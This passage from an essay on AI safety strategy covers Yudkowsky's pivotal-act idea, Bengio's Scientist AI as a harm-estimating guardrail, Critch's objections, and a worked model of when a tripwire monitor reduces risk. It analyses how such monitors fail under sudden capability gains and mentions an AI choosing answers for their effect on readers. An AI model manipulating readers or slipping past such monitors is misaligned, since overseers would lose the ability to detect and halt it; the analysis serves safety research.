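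Mathematics has moved from specialised systems towards general models, although both men thought it the easiest subject to confine. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, after experts had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, it reached the gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini, its general model, which read the problems in English. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

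Machines can now produce many checkable proofs. But nobody has found a theorem whose proof would amount to a pivotal task, so the exception Yudkowsky made in 2021 still has no use.

Astra is excellent at both mathematics and breaking into computers, as the comparison with red and blue cars would suggest. But OpenAI trained it on both, so we can't tell from its record whether a system trained only on mathematics would have learned to hack. Astra is also an example of what developers choose to build. General models sell better and can draw on everything people have written, and a laboratory in a hurry would find it easier to adapt one than to train a molecular designer from scratch. Narrow use of a general model is therefore the most likely of the six scenarios at present, and the simplest tripwire doesn't work in that scenario.

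### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different way to get scientific work from a powerful system. Their Scientist AI would explain the world without acting in it. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system would have no lasting goals or built-in awareness of its own situation.

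It also keeps track of its uncertainty. Instead of choosing one theory, it weighs the answers of all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory of how a pump binds its ion has a probability of 70% and implies a 90% chance that the pump will work. A rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies a 20% chance. The Scientist AI would estimate the overall chance as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate 90%, and the engineers would be overconfident.

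Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI to speed up research, including research on how to build safe superintelligence. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. This guardrail would do part of a tripwire's job, but it would evaluate actions and not the thoughts that precede them.

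The Scientist AI proposal removes a system's goals rather than its knowledge, which is what limited AI removes. A Scientist AI could study psychology or politics, so it might do some of the tasks that require awareness. A laboratory that built one would want its tripwire to detect answers chosen for their effect on the reader, because a mention of the reader would not by itself indicate a problem.

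Yudkowsky granted that a planner that considers only hypothetical problems might be somewhat safer, but he thought it would be one line of code away from a dangerous system, since anybody could give it the real world as its problem and carry out the plan it wrote. The same is true of an excellent question-answering system if somebody repeatedly asks it what to do next. Bengio and colleagues propose a research plan but don't report a finished system that could be tested to see whether it still lacks goals when it is highly capable.

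### Objections to attempting a pivotal task

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that intending a pivotal act does harm even if nobody ever carries one out. A team that plans to shut down all its competitors will find it hard to cooperate with them in good faith. Other laboratories and governments will fear the team, which gives competitors more reason to hurry. Critch also thinks the usual case for such a plan wrongly assumes that the team has to do everything itself. As its systems became more capable, the team could demonstrate them to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help bring about legitimate restrictions.

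Defenders answer that the plans should be judged by which gives the better chance of survival, and that listing one plan's drawbacks doesn't settle this. They doubt that demonstrations would persuade governments to act. They point to gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments hadn't banned it, even though they had seen frightening results and had many proposals. One defender admitted about a year later that the world had moved slightly closer to restricting AI than he had expected. Other defenders add that companies already have so many reasons to race that one more makes little difference.

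Critch's objection is strongest against tasks that disable other people's computers, and weaker against Arbital's uploading example, in which the laboratory uses its machine on its own volunteers. But competitors can't see which task a secretive laboratory has in mind. A tripwire doesn't remove their fear, and they may doubt that the laboratory has one. If outside inspectors could examine the tripwire and had to approve every restart, the laboratory would give up some secrecy, and competitors would have something to check. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is pessimistic about cooperation throughout, but in it Yudkowsky credits Critch with the reminder that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since people who think coordination is impossible won't try it.

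Other critics argue that skill at nanotechnology would not be enough. If a laboratory melted the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy, and factories would soon be making chips again. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to defeat armies or run governments, which would require an AI that understood people thoroughly. That would move the task from gradual broadening to the scenario that requires awareness. Critics also point out that factories, supply chains and tests take time, however good the design. If Yudkowsky is right that the laboratory has at most two years, a brain scanner that takes three years to build would arrive too late.

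Defenders reply that melting GPUs was only meant to illustrate scale. With uploading, the AI would design the scanner and then stop. People would test the scanner on small pieces of tissue and on animals before using it on a person, and the uploaded researchers would handle the questions that involve other people. This keeps the AI's work within chemistry and engineering. It is still unclear whether anyone can design such a scanner without a deep understanding of the brain, and whether computers fast enough to run the uploaded brains would let somebody else build a dangerous AI first.

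Ngo named two milder tasks. One was monitoring AI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without suspecting each other of racing, and the other was producing evidence of the danger strong enough to make leaders slow down. He predicted that Yudkowsky would not think them pivotal. Both tasks would provoke less fear than melting GPUs, but they are about people, so the molecular designer's tripwire would be no use for either.

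### What a tripwire is worth

A tripwire is appealing partly because it lets engineers restrict a system a little less, but doing so can cancel the tripwire's benefit. Engineers who trust the alarm may build a more capable designer or drop another safeguard.

Suppose that without a tripwire the project has a probability g of ending in disaster through gradual broadening and a probability s of ending in disaster through sudden broadening. The tripwire prevents a share c of the gradual disasters and none of the sudden ones. Because people trust it, they take chances that raise both probabilities by a proportion k. Then

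risk with the tripwire = (1 + k) × [(1 − c) × g + s]

and the tripwire makes the project safer only if

k < c × g ÷ [(1 − c) × g + s]

The table assumes a total risk of 10% without a tripwire and sets c at 80%, which has to include the chance that the staff respect the alarm.

| Gradual disaster (g) | Sudden disaster (s) | Risk with tripwire, same behaviour | Risk with tripwire, 50% more risk-taking | Extra risk-taking that cancels the benefit |
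|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 257% |
| 5% | 5% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 67% |
| 1% | 9% | 9.2% | 13.8% | 9% |

The top row applies if abilities broaden gradually, as Shah believes. The tripwire then removes most of the risk, and it still helps even if it makes the engineers a good deal bolder. The bottom row applies if the change is sudden. In that case the tripwire is nearly worthless, and it does harm if it makes the engineers even 10% bolder. With a narrow tool, g and s are both close to zero, so the tripwire hardly matters.

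The table counts every successful halt as a disaster avoided, which Yudkowsky would dispute. Suppose the laboratory finds no remedy after half of these halts, and a competitor causes the disaster instead. In the middle row, the risk with the tripwire then rises from 6% to 8%, and a 25% increase in risk-taking is enough to cancel the benefit.

All these probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real values of g and s. The laboratory has more control over k. It can decide how capable a designer to build and which other safeguards to keep on the assumption that there will be no tripwire, and then install one.
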